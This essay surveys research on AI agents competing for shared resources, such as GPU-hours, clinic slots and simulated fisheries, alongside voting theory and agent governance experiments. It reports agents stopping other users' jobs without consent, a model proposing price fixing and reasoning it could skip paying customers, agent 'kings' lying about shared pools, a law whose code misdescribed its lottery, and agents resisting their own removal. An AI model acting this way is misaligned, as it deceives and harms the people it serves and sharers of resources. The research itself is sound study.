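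These users behave much like Kavka's angels, who copy uncompromising neighbours because those neighbours do well. The agents only follow instructions. The simulation also leaves out much that might help, since its agents are anonymous, cannot talk and have only two possible moves. Its users know how much others earn, and the results depend on how strongly they respond to those earnings. The simulation therefore shows where competition between users could lead, but it is weaker evidence of what agents would do if nobody told them to be selfish.

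### One agent for each user

A company whose employees share a resource could give each employee their own agent or have one agent serve them all. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios. In the scenarios closest to the cluster with 90 GPU-hours, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens. In one, they wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. In other scenarios, users had code changes to finish before a release, patients to book into a full clinic, or a group order to place.

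The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. Scores for the token budget and the code changes are percentages of the best achievable value. Scores for the clinic show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot they took got a new one, in scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

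| Setting | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Token budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Agents sharing a token budget achieved only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5 when they could not exchange messages. Talking helped, but many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

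Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check whether people agreed with its judgements.

Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. The score adds up the value of finished jobs, based on priorities the researchers assigned, so stopping a low-value job to make room for a high-value one counts as a gain. The user whose job was stopped might well object to losing it and to the value the researchers gave it. Opus 5 agents left other users' jobs alone and shared the results more evenly.

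The separate agents did much better when given shared priorities. In the contest over code changes, Paliskara and colleagues appointed a lead agent, told every agent how the release manager ranked the changes, and had the lead drop the lowest-ranked one. Both models then reached 97%, better than the single agent. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the ranking and no lead. The agents could already carry out a good plan but had lacked a shared ranking. The release manager supplied one, though nobody asked the agents' users whether it was fair.

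Some failures had causes other than conflict. When facts about clinic patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents failed to book some of the patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often chose a later day because they were unwilling to displace a routine appointment. Stricter instructions to book urgent patients on the same day and act on what they heard raised their success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. In the group orders, agents often paid before a relevant message had reached them. When the software made them read their messages before paying, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without this change.

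### Conflict, ignorance or imitation

Ignorance made several of these conflicts worse. In the test with three languages, agents escalated while they thought the others were saboteurs, and many stopped once they understood what the others were trying to do. They still disagreed, because the program could have only one language, so they had to hold a contest, ask a human, or give up. A useful further test would give all three agents the same target language. If they still fought, opposed instructions could not be the whole cause. The mathematics incident suggests that agents might fight even then, since no agent's problem required another agent to fail.

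Another possibility is that the agents were imitating people. Models learn from human writing, including many stories about rivals and territory, and an agent that finds a stranger changing its files may act as a character in such a story would. Tests that look artificial could encourage this. In a simulation described in the June system card, Fable 5 ran a vending machine business against agents based on other models and was told that only the most profitable agents would survive. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

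Imitation does not easily explain the differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 presumably learned from many of the same human stories, yet one mostly ended the language test by force or not at all, and the other mostly by truce. The energy experiment is weaker evidence against imitation. Its agents had the same instructions whether supplies were plentiful or short, and they drained the reserve only during shortages. But people also hoard during shortages, so the agents may have been copying them. An agent that shuts down another's work causes the same disruption whether or not it is acting out a story.

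The best evidence that the agents' goals really conflicted comes from the runs in which they had turned to peaceful means. When the Rust agent proposed a contest, it already knew what the other two wanted and was looking for terms they would accept, but it still searched for the measure that would make Rust win.

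## What happens when agents vote on how to divide a resource

The three agents that rewrote one program in different languages often ended their dispute by agreeing to a truce or a contest. Agents that can't reach such an agreement could vote instead.

Suppose the agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio vote on how to divide their 90 GPU-hours. Suppose also that each job would now benefit from every extra hour, up to all 90. Each agent votes for whichever division gives its own job more hours, and two votes pass a proposal.

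| Current division (bank, laboratory, studio) | Proposal that beats it | Agents that vote for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 0 | 0, 60, 30 | Laboratory and studio |
| 0, 60, 30 | 30, 0, 60 | Bank and studio |
| 30, 0, 60 | 45, 45, 0 | Bank and laboratory |
| 30, 30, 30 | 45, 45, 0 | Bank and laboratory |

After three votes, the group is back at its starting division of 45, 45 and 0. An equal split doesn't stop the cycle, because the bank and the laboratory can each gain 15 hours by voting to leave the studio with nothing. Any other division can also be outvoted, since two agents can always take hours from the third and share them.

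All three agents may know every figure in the table and exactly what the others want. None of them votes by mistake, so more information would not end the cycle.

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives its simplest form, with three voters and three options. Suppose three agents are choosing a programming language. One ranks Python first, then Rust, then Go. Another ranks Rust first, then Go, then Python, and the last ranks Go first, then Python, then Rust. Two of the three agents prefer Python to Rust, two prefer Rust to Go, and two prefer Go to Python, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each agent does.

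### The power to set the agenda

When every division loses to some other, the result depends on which proposals come to a vote and when the voting stops. Suppose each agent starts with 30 hours and the bank's agent chooses the proposals. It first proposes 45 hours for itself, 45 for the laboratory and none for the studio, which passes with the laboratory's support. It then proposes 88 for itself and one for each of the others, which passes because the studio prefers one hour to none. The laboratory and the studio each voted for a change that helped them at the time, but both end up with 29 fewer hours than they had at the start.

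McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed that an agenda setter can exploit such cycles to reach any outcome it wants. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proved that when policies differ in several respects, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other.

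The laboratory's agent would have kept its 30 hours if it had foreseen the second vote, but foresight does not always protect voters. Earlier work had concluded that voters' foresight limits an agenda setter who must fix the order of proposals in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and found that the setter can then get its favourite outcome even from voters who foresee everything. This requires enough rounds, and for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there must be an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. When the group is dividing a fixed sum by majority vote, three rounds are enough.

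To see why, suppose a fourth agent, the setter, runs the vote. It can't vote but wants hours for its own job, and the three voters start with 30 hours each. In the last round, it can offer two voters a few seconds more than they have and take the third voter's 30 hours. With two rounds left, the voter that expects to lose everything in the last round will accept a few seconds. The setter needs only one more vote, which it can get by offering another voter slightly more than 30 hours, so it can end up with about 60. With three rounds left, two of the voters know they will have almost nothing if the first proposal fails. Both will accept slightly more than that, so the setter takes nearly all 90 hours.

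Foresight doesn't protect the voters, because each correctly predicts that the other two will accept very little. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with models that have no final round, where the setter has much less power because the question can always be reopened. A cluster that must start its jobs at midnight does have a final round, which helps the setter.

### Rules about who may propose

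A group can stop the cycle by restricting who may make proposals. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) model such a rule in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. The group draws one member at random to propose a division. If a majority accepts it, the bargaining ends. Otherwise, the group draws again. These rules produce an equilibrium that is missing from voting models without institutional rules.

Suppose the three agents are patient, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another round. If they reject a proposal, each is equally likely to make the next one, so each can expect 30 hours on average. An agent will therefore accept an offer of 30. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it gives 30 hours to one agent and nothing to the other, and keeps 60.

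Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, gives the general formula. With n agents and a discount factor of δ, the proposer keeps a share of

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

and gives δ/n to each of the partners it needs. If the three agents value the next round at only 80% of the current one, the proposer keeps 66 hours and its partner accepts 24. With nine patient agents, the proposer keeps 50 hours and buys four votes for 10 each, and the other four agents get nothing.

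These rules produce a quick but very unequal decision. If the agents repeat the procedure every night, each averages 30 hours, but that doesn't much help an agent whose job has to finish tonight. The prediction also assumes that agents don't base their strategies on what happened in earlier rounds. Squintani shows that if they do, five or more sufficiently patient agents can sustain any division by punishing proposers who depart from it.

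Letting agents amend proposals makes the division more equal but can delay agreement. In Squintani's version for three patient agents, the proposer asks for 54 hours and offers 36 to one partner. The group then draws one of the other two agents, which can send the proposal to a vote or replace it. The partner would send it to a vote. If the excluded agent is drawn, it claims the 54 hours and offers the same partner 36, so the group needs another round. On average, the original proposer and its partner get 36 hours each and the excluded agent gets 18.

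In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) find that amendments cause longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. A proposer doesn't know who will get the chance to amend, and often does better by satisfying only some of the possible amenders and risking a delay. The delays can hurt members so much that, before the first proposer is drawn, every member would prefer a rule that forbids amendments.

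The outcome also depends on what happens when a proposal fails. In Kalandrakis (2007), *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, a committee divides a new dollar each period, and the previous division stands if the members reject the new proposal. From the third period on, the proposer takes the whole dollar. Suppose the bank had all 90 hours last night and the laboratory proposes tonight. The studio will get nothing if the proposal fails, so it loses nothing tonight by voting to give the laboratory all 90 hours.

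People may share more equally than these models predict. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) suggests that a proposer who finds the game hard to work out may offer a more equal split in case someone has misjudged what would happen next. Agents that could calculate every later round would not need to do this, so better reasoning might make their proposals less equal.

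### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. Arrow looked for a social choice rule, meaning a procedure that turns several parties' preferences into one decision. In this case the rule had to turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. It also had to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
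- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts that option higher.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking must always follow.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting between pairs of options can produce a cycle. Giving points for each place in a voter's ranking avoids cycles, but moving a third option up or down can change which of two others scores higher. Dropping the requirement that the group's preferences form a ranking doesn't help much. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that keeping Arrow's other conditions leads to a cycle that can run through every option,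 in which case the group's preferences don't separate good options from bad ones.

The theorem assumes the rule already has everyone's complete and honest rankings. A shared memory could only supply those same rankings, so it doesn't weaken any of the theorem's conditions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow required a voting rule to work for any rankings because a group looks for a rule before it knows its members' preferences. Agents that already know one another's rankings could choose a rule that works well for those rankings alone. But each agent would also know which option each rule would select, so choosing a rule would reopen the original dispute. The group would also need a new rule whenever the jobs changed. The economist Serge Kolm argued that rankings nobody has also matter when a group has to justify its rule. If tonight's vote favours the laboratory,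 the other agents can reasonably ask whether the rule would have favoured it however they had voted.

### When a false ballot pays

Arrow's theorem doesn't address voters who lie about their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, for some sets of preferences, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. This is true of any voting rule that selects a single winner without using chance, lets at least three options win, and has no dictator.

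Suppose five agents vote on which programming language to use. The language with the most first-choice votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Two agents put Python first and two put Rust first. The fifth prefers Go, then Rust, then Python. If all five vote honestly, Python and Rust tie with two votes each, and Python wins the tie-break. If the fifth agent votes for Rust instead, Rust wins by three votes to two.

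Shared knowledge makes this easier. An agent that knew nothing about the other ballots might vote for Go hoping it would win, but one that can read them knows which false ballot will work. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 600 small elections under five voting rules. In each, a language model sees the other four ballots and its own assigned preferences. A false ballot would help it in exactly half of the elections.

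The paper reports no scores for language models, but it shows that the task requires little searching. With five options there are at most 120 possible rankings, so a program can try them all and find any that would improve the voter's result. Even a voter that picked a valid ballot at random would improve its result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible.

### Choosing an agent's goals

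False ballots would be much harder to cast if others could read an agent's preferences directly from its code, because the voting system could then fill in the ballot itself. Today's models are too opaque for this. Even with perfect inspection, principals could still cheat, because they could make any false ballot honest by changing their agent's goals. For example, the principal of the agent that prefers Go could instruct it to prefer Rust, and an inspector would find that the agent sincerely prefers Rust.

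*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who give false information to the software that acts for them. In one example, two firms make the same product, and each tells its agent what production costs. The agents then learn how much to produce. Suppose each firm earns $200 if both tell the truth. If one firm understates its costs by a quarter, its agent produces 50% more and the rival's agent responds by producing 25% less. The firm that lied now earns $225. But its rival has the same incentive to lie, and when each firm tells the lie that is best for it given the other's, each earns only $144.

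The best goals to give an agent depend on how many votes a proposal needs to pass. The table below again uses Baron and Ferejohn's game with three patient agents. The bank fixes the smallest offer its agent will accept, and the other two agents know this and respond as well as they can.

| Smallest offer the bank's agent accepts | Bank's average hours if two votes are enough | Bank's average hours if all three must agree |
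|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 34 | 20 |
| Whatever it could expect by waiting | 30 | 30 |
| 40 hours | 18 | 40 |

When two votes are enough, an undemanding agent does well because every proposer wants it as a partner. A stubborn agent gets nothing unless it makes the proposal itself. When all three must agree, nobody can leave out the stubborn agent, so it gets its 40 hours.

Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, found the same trade-off among representatives who vote on a shared project and on who pays for it. If a proposal needs a large majority, each district gains by sending someone less keen on the project than its own voters, because the others will have to offer more to win that person's vote. If a small majority is enough, a district does better by sending an enthusiast, who is more likely to be included in the winning coalition. In Harstad's model, unanimity would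 lead to the best choice of projects if representatives shared their districts' preferences. But when districts choose representatives strategically, unanimity leads them to send reluctant ones, who turn down worthwhile projects.

Harstad assumes that everyone can see what the representatives want. Readable code would make that true of AI agents, and so make the tactic more effective, because instructions to hold out for 40 hours change the other agents' offers only if those agents know about the instructions. By inspecting the code, they can confirm that an agent has its stated goals, but not whether its principal shares them.

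### Ways out and what they cost

Majority voting works well when the options lie along a line and each agent likes options less the further they are from its favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose three agents vote on how many hours to hold in reserve for emergencies, and they want 10, 20 and 40. The agents that want 20 and 40 would vote for 20 over any lower number, and the agents that want 10 and 20 would vote for it over any higher number, so 20 wins. Agents also gain nothing by lying. If the agent that wants 40 claimed to want 80, the middle choice would still be 20.

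It takes two numbers to describe a division of the hours among three agents, so the possible divisions can't be arranged along a single line. The agents could instead vote on one number, such as the percentage of the hours to share equally, with the rest going to the job with the nearest deadline. The two agents with later deadlines would vote for 100%, and the equal split would win. But the agent with the nearest deadline would have no reason to accept a vote limited to that question. An agenda setter may also undo the arrangement, since Ali and colleagues found that agenda setters can gain power by tying a simple question to other issues.

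A group can also avoid Arrow's result by using more information than rankings contain. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that more rules become possible if the group can compare how much its members gain or lose. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to automated systems that share out scarce resources. If a rule respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant options, and doesn't react abruptly to tiny errors, it must rank outcomes by a single formula applied to the members' costs.

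These conditions allow more than one formula. When a power grid can't accept all the output of its customers' solar panels, for example, an operator could minimise the total power wasted or the largest cut to any one customer. It could also maximise the sum of the logarithms of what the customers may supply, which guarantees that nobody is cut off completely. Harsanyi's weighted sum is another option, but the weights still have to be chosen.

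Unlike a person, an AI agent can have an explicit score for every outcome in its program, but these scores don't settle such comparisons. Doubling all of an agent's scores changes none of its choices, so nobody can tell from the agents' code whether ten points for the bank's agent matter as much as ten points for the studio's.

An obvious remedy is to put all the agents on a common scale by dividing each one's costs by the gap between its best and worst options. However, changing one option's costs can then change how the others rank, as an example from Hall and colleagues shows. Suppose plan X delays the bank's job by 2 hours and the laboratory's by 4, plan Y does the reverse, and plan Z delays both by 3. Each agent's gap is 2 hours, so the scaled delays add up to 3 for both X and Y. If Z's delays then change to 1 hour for the bank and 8 for the laboratory, the gaps become 3 and 6 hours.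 X's total is now 4/3 and Y's is 5/3, so X wins with the lower total, although neither plan has changed. An agent could exploit this by altering the scores of an option that nobody intends to choose.

Neither theorem, as stated above, covers rules that use chance. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes this point about Arrow's theorem. The simplest such rule draws one agent at random and lets it decide. No agent can gain by lying about its favourite option, and each has the same chance of being drawn. But the agent that is drawn will take all 90 hours, which can be wasteful. If an agent can finish 20 tasks with 30 hours but only 36 with 90, an equal split lets every agent finish 20, while a one-in-three chance of all the hours lets each finish only 12 on average.

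Machines have an advantage with lotteries because they can generate random numbers that all of them can check, and a program can carry out the result automatically so that the loser can't refuse it. They still have to agree beforehand on the odds, which options to include, and who gets a ticket. Deciding who gets a ticket is harder when a principal can copy its agent.

Side payments let the winners compensate the losers. In the earlier example of two agents with a shared codebase, choosing Python over Rust gains one agent 30 hours and loses the other 20. Any payment worth between 20 and 30 hours would leave both better off with Python than with Rust. Agents could make thousands of such payments a night with little effort, provided they had already settled who owned what.

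However, side payments bring the cycle back when a majority can decide who pays. Two agents are then tempted to tax the third, just as they are tempted to outvote it when dividing hours. Ali and colleagues prove that adding payments to any decision lets the agenda setter get its way unless some voter has a veto. Payments therefore work best when everyone they affect must consent, though that requirement gives an advantage to whoever sends a stubborn agent.

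### How much the theorems rule out

The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Critics reply that the theorem shows only that no procedure is perfect for every possible set of rankings, and a group may never have the rankings that cause trouble. If three agents rank three options at random, the chance of a majority cycle is only 1 in 18. Cycles should be rarer among agents with similar preferences.

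False ballots aren't always harmful either. When the agent that preferred Go pretended to prefer Rust, the winner changed from a language chosen by alphabetical order to one that three of the five agents preferred.

Agenda setters may also have less freedom than McKelvey's results suggest. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller studied voters who each have an ideal policy and judge other policies by their distance from it. They found that moving such a group towards the centre of its members' views is much easier than moving it away, so a plausible agenda will probably lead to a central outcome.

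Some defenders of democracy hope that discussion will prevent cycles. Ingham (2013) finds no good theoretical reason or solid evidence that it will. However, Ingham also argues that the paradoxes are less of a problem for direct democracy than for Riker's view, which gives ordinary citizens a limited role.

These replies work better for a choice between programming languages than for the division of GPU-hours. When each agent wants only more hours for itself, a cycle is certain, because whatever the division, a majority would prefer some other one. The cycle would disappear if the agents cared about more than their own shares. If just two of the three always voted for the more equal division, an equal split would beat every alternative.

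The group could also start with 30 hours each and require unanimous consent for any change. The equal split would then survive, because no agent would agree to give up hours without something in return. But the unanimity requirement would equally protect a starting division of 90, 0 and 0, so the agents would need to agree on where to start.

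## How AI agents have used votes, laws and leaders in experiments

The theorems about voting apply to any group, but they don't show how AI agents will actually use a vote. Much of the evidence on that comes from simulated fisheries.

### The GovSim fishery

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as a lake of fish. In each round the agents decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The fish they leave behind double, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake is full at 100 tons and five agents catch 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons double and the lake is full again. If they catch 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons after one round and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third.

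According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. A hint helped, and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that it told agents how large a catch would empty the lake if everyone took that much.

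GovSim's agents could discuss the lake but could not make binding decisions about it. Later experiments added votes on rules, elected leaders, punishments, unequal powers and laws that software carries out.

### Voting on a rule or a leader

Gupta and colleagues simulated a fishery in which agents had to learn from experience how their catches affected the stock. Agents could see how some of the others were doing and imitate the successful ones. They could also pay to punish an agent they disapproved of. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a short rule in plain language and the group voted. Every agent received the winning rule, but only the agents themselves could enforce it, by punishing each other.

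The researchers then removed the voting, the imitation or both. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds, out of a possible 50, before the fish ran out or an agent starved. Imitation alone raised this to 17.6 rounds and voting alone to 27.1. Imitation probably helped so little because the agent that does best in one round may have overfished, so copying it spreads overfishing. Kavka's uncompromising angels multiply for a similar reason.

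Voting did not help every model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups based on the other two models tested lasted 32.3.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents vote for leaders instead of rules. In a typical group, four of the eight agents were candidates, and prompts gave each candidate a personality. "Altruistic" candidates put the group's catch ahead of their own, "prosocial" ones valued both, "individualistic" ones cared mainly about their own, and "competitive" ones also wanted the others to catch less. Before each of six rounds, the candidates published plans for the lake, and the other four agents elected one of them by plurality vote.

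Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4% more fish. They also did better on average than groups with one permanent leader, but that average combines very different leaders. The table gives the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|
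| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 | 182 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 3.2 | 165 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Groups did better with a permanent prosocial leader than with elections, so elections were mainly useful as protection against a bad leader. Voters usually gave competitive candidates little or no support. Elections also need good candidates. When the prompts allowed deception and the candidates were one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive agent, groups survived for 1.8 rounds, slightly less than groups with no leader.

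Part of the benefit may have come from adding agents instructed to show restraint, since the groups without leaders had no such agents. But a permanent altruistic leader was only one agent in eight, and its own small catch could hardly have sustained the lake for three more rounds, so the others must have taken some notice of its plan.

The election made one plan official, but the decision was not binding. Each agent still chose its own catch in private and was free to ignore the plan.

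### Laws written as code

Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, gave agents the power to make binding laws in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 2026). Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less can draw on its savings, but if those run out it starves and leaves the game for good.

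After fishing, the agents discuss the situation and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns any errors to the agent that wrote it to fix. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the group repeals it.

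Rehm tested eight models at three levels of supply, with 40 games for each arrangement. The five agents always needed a total of 35 units a round. The last two columns of the table show the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A game could still count as a success if the group removed a member by law.

| Supply | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
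|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to have helped under abundance, but the evidence is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. That figure rises to 21% after correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made. The 2.5% under fatal scarcity represents a single successful game.

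### Voting to remove a member

Under fatal scarcity, the lake could eventually support only 28 units of fishing per round, exactly what four agents need. A group with no reserves could therefore save most of its members by removing one in time. The agents recognized this and wrote laws to remove a member, but then voted those laws down.

Across the three levels of supply, the agents proposed 2,171 valid bills and passed 531. Bills to limit catches made up 46.6% of the total, and 35.4% of those passed. Bills to immediately remove a named member made up 16.9%, and only 1.6% of those passed.

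Almost all removal laws set a general rule rather than naming anyone in their code, and the test run showed whom the rule had picked. In the games under fatal scarcity, agents without extra time to reason voted for their own removal bill 66.1% of the time when it picked only others, but 18.9% when it picked its author.

In the one successful game, the agents passed an unusual law that removed four of the five of them, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favor came from agents it removed. According to the description in its code, the law used a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The voters could not have checked this because they saw only a summary and the list of agents to be removed.

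Rehm then took a law from one of the games and showed different versions of it to agents one at a time.

| What the ballot showed | Share of agents in favour |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal of a named agent | 8.3% |
| Immediate removal of one unnamed agent | 15.0% |
| Later removal of a named agent | 32.6% |
| Later removal, with nobody named | 54.7% |

The second figure comes from a follow-up test in which the first and last versions got almost the same support as before. Delay made more difference than anonymity. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed, anonymous law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most understood what they were approving. Showing voters the full code instead raised that share to 80%. It also made them less willing to pass either kind of law, but the delayed law still got about eight times as much support as the immediate one.

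A delayed law may never remove anyone, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. Of the 66 delayed laws that passed in the games, only 24 were followed by a removal, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. But this can't explain the third row of the table, where the law got about four times as much support as immediate removal even though the ballot stated that it would remove a particular agent.

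When a delayed law did not name the agent it would remove, agents were as willing to vote for their own removal as for another agent's. Naming the agent reduced support by 38.6 percentage points if it was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent. The agents could agree on a rule more easily when they did not know whom it would hurt. Telling them made their understanding of the law accurate but also gave them a reason to disagree.

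The agents' concern for themselves was also easy to change. In a separate test under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots. Adding a short note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling agents to look after themselves reduced it to 2.5%. Whoever writes the prompts can therefore largely decide whether any agent in such a group is willing to leave.

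Another note said that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the law provided. This note reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with only 10 points for a note saying that the removed agent would not survive.

### Law in extreme want

Hume thought that the rules of justice lapse in extreme want, when following them would no longer save anyone. The agents' behaviour partly fits this. Once the lake could not feed everyone, laws did little to prevent starvation, but the agents kept making them. They proposed about 1.9 valid bills a round under both abundance and fatal scarcity, and passed about a quarter in each case.

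The experiment is a limited test of Hume's claim because software carried out every law. Unlike Hume's shipwreck survivors, an agent in Rehm's game could not take fish from another's account or ignore a law that removed it, although it could overfish. The results do not show whether agents in extreme need would obey a law they could break.

A version of the game that started with 100 units of fish in the treasury tested the other half of Hume's idea, that justice becomes useful again when scarcity is moderate. The lake supplied seven units too few each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. But the agents had to pass a law to distribute the fish. The share of successful games rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Removal laws fell from 23% to 6% of all bills.

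Most groups failed even when the treasury held enough fish to save them. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its games, but five of the eight models never succeeded. Moderate scarcity made a good law possible, but the agents still had to write it, pass it and avoid emptying the lake.

Giving the agents more time to reason, but no treasury, also raised the success rate to 27.5%. These groups passed 62% of their bills instead of 24%. More reasoning made the agents more willing to pass painful laws, but all eleven groups that succeeded still removed members.

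### Agents with more power than the rest

Rehm tested whether taking away the vote would help groups whose voters reject the laws that would save them. Under fatal scarcity, one agent in each group, the dictator, could enact any valid law alone. Every removal law then took effect, and 15% of games succeeded, compared with 2.5% under voting. The difference could be chance, and all six successes came from two of the eight models. The software also blocked any law that would remove the dictator.

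The dictators enacted 3.3 laws per game, slightly fewer than the voting groups' 3.7. Agents with more time to reason enacted 10.6. Some of the dictators' failures may therefore reflect how little they governed rather than what happens when one agent governs actively.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studied power without lawmaking. Four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to a maximum of $120. In the equal version, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. A "boss" could also take up to $30 but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. In another version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and could lie about it.

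The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the equal game, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. Kings gave a false figure in 93.9% of the rounds examined. Most of them reported too little, which encouraged the others to hold back and left more for the king.

To test whether the models were imitating the greedy kings of human stories, the experimenter replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models. The word "king" was not the cause in either model, since GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in about one round and GPT-4o still preserved it for all 12 rounds.

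The game copies an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker published in 2011. Human kings played a single round and took an average of $18.16. In the first round of their games, GPT-4o kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. The GPT-4o-mini kings took four times as much as the humans, even though they had more to lose because their games had later rounds.

Agents can also try to restrain one another by punishing those who take too much. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents join an institution whose members could pay to punish others. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reasoning models declined to punish and lived off others' contributions more often than other models, which left everyone worse off.

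This seems to conflict with Rehm's finding that reasoning helped, but enforcement worked differently in the two experiments. An agent that pays to punish a neighbour bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everybody, so a good reasoner may decide to leave the punishing to someone else. In Rehm's fishery, software enforced the laws at no cost to the voters.

### Five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI built something closer to a whole society than the fishery experiments, which give agents one problem and a short list of possible laws. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools for talking, working, writing, voting and breaking the law. The agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. To recharge, they needed credits, which they could earn by persuading other agents that their work deserved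 a grant. Proposals at the town hall needed 70% approval and could amend the constitution, create a tool or remove an agent.

Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used all four models. The company ran each town several times but reports only one representative run of each, so the exact numbers would differ in another run. It used cheaper versions of the models rather than their makers' best.

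| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agents in Grok's town died out in about four days of violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all of them died within a week. Proposals reached their town hall, but nobody voted on them.

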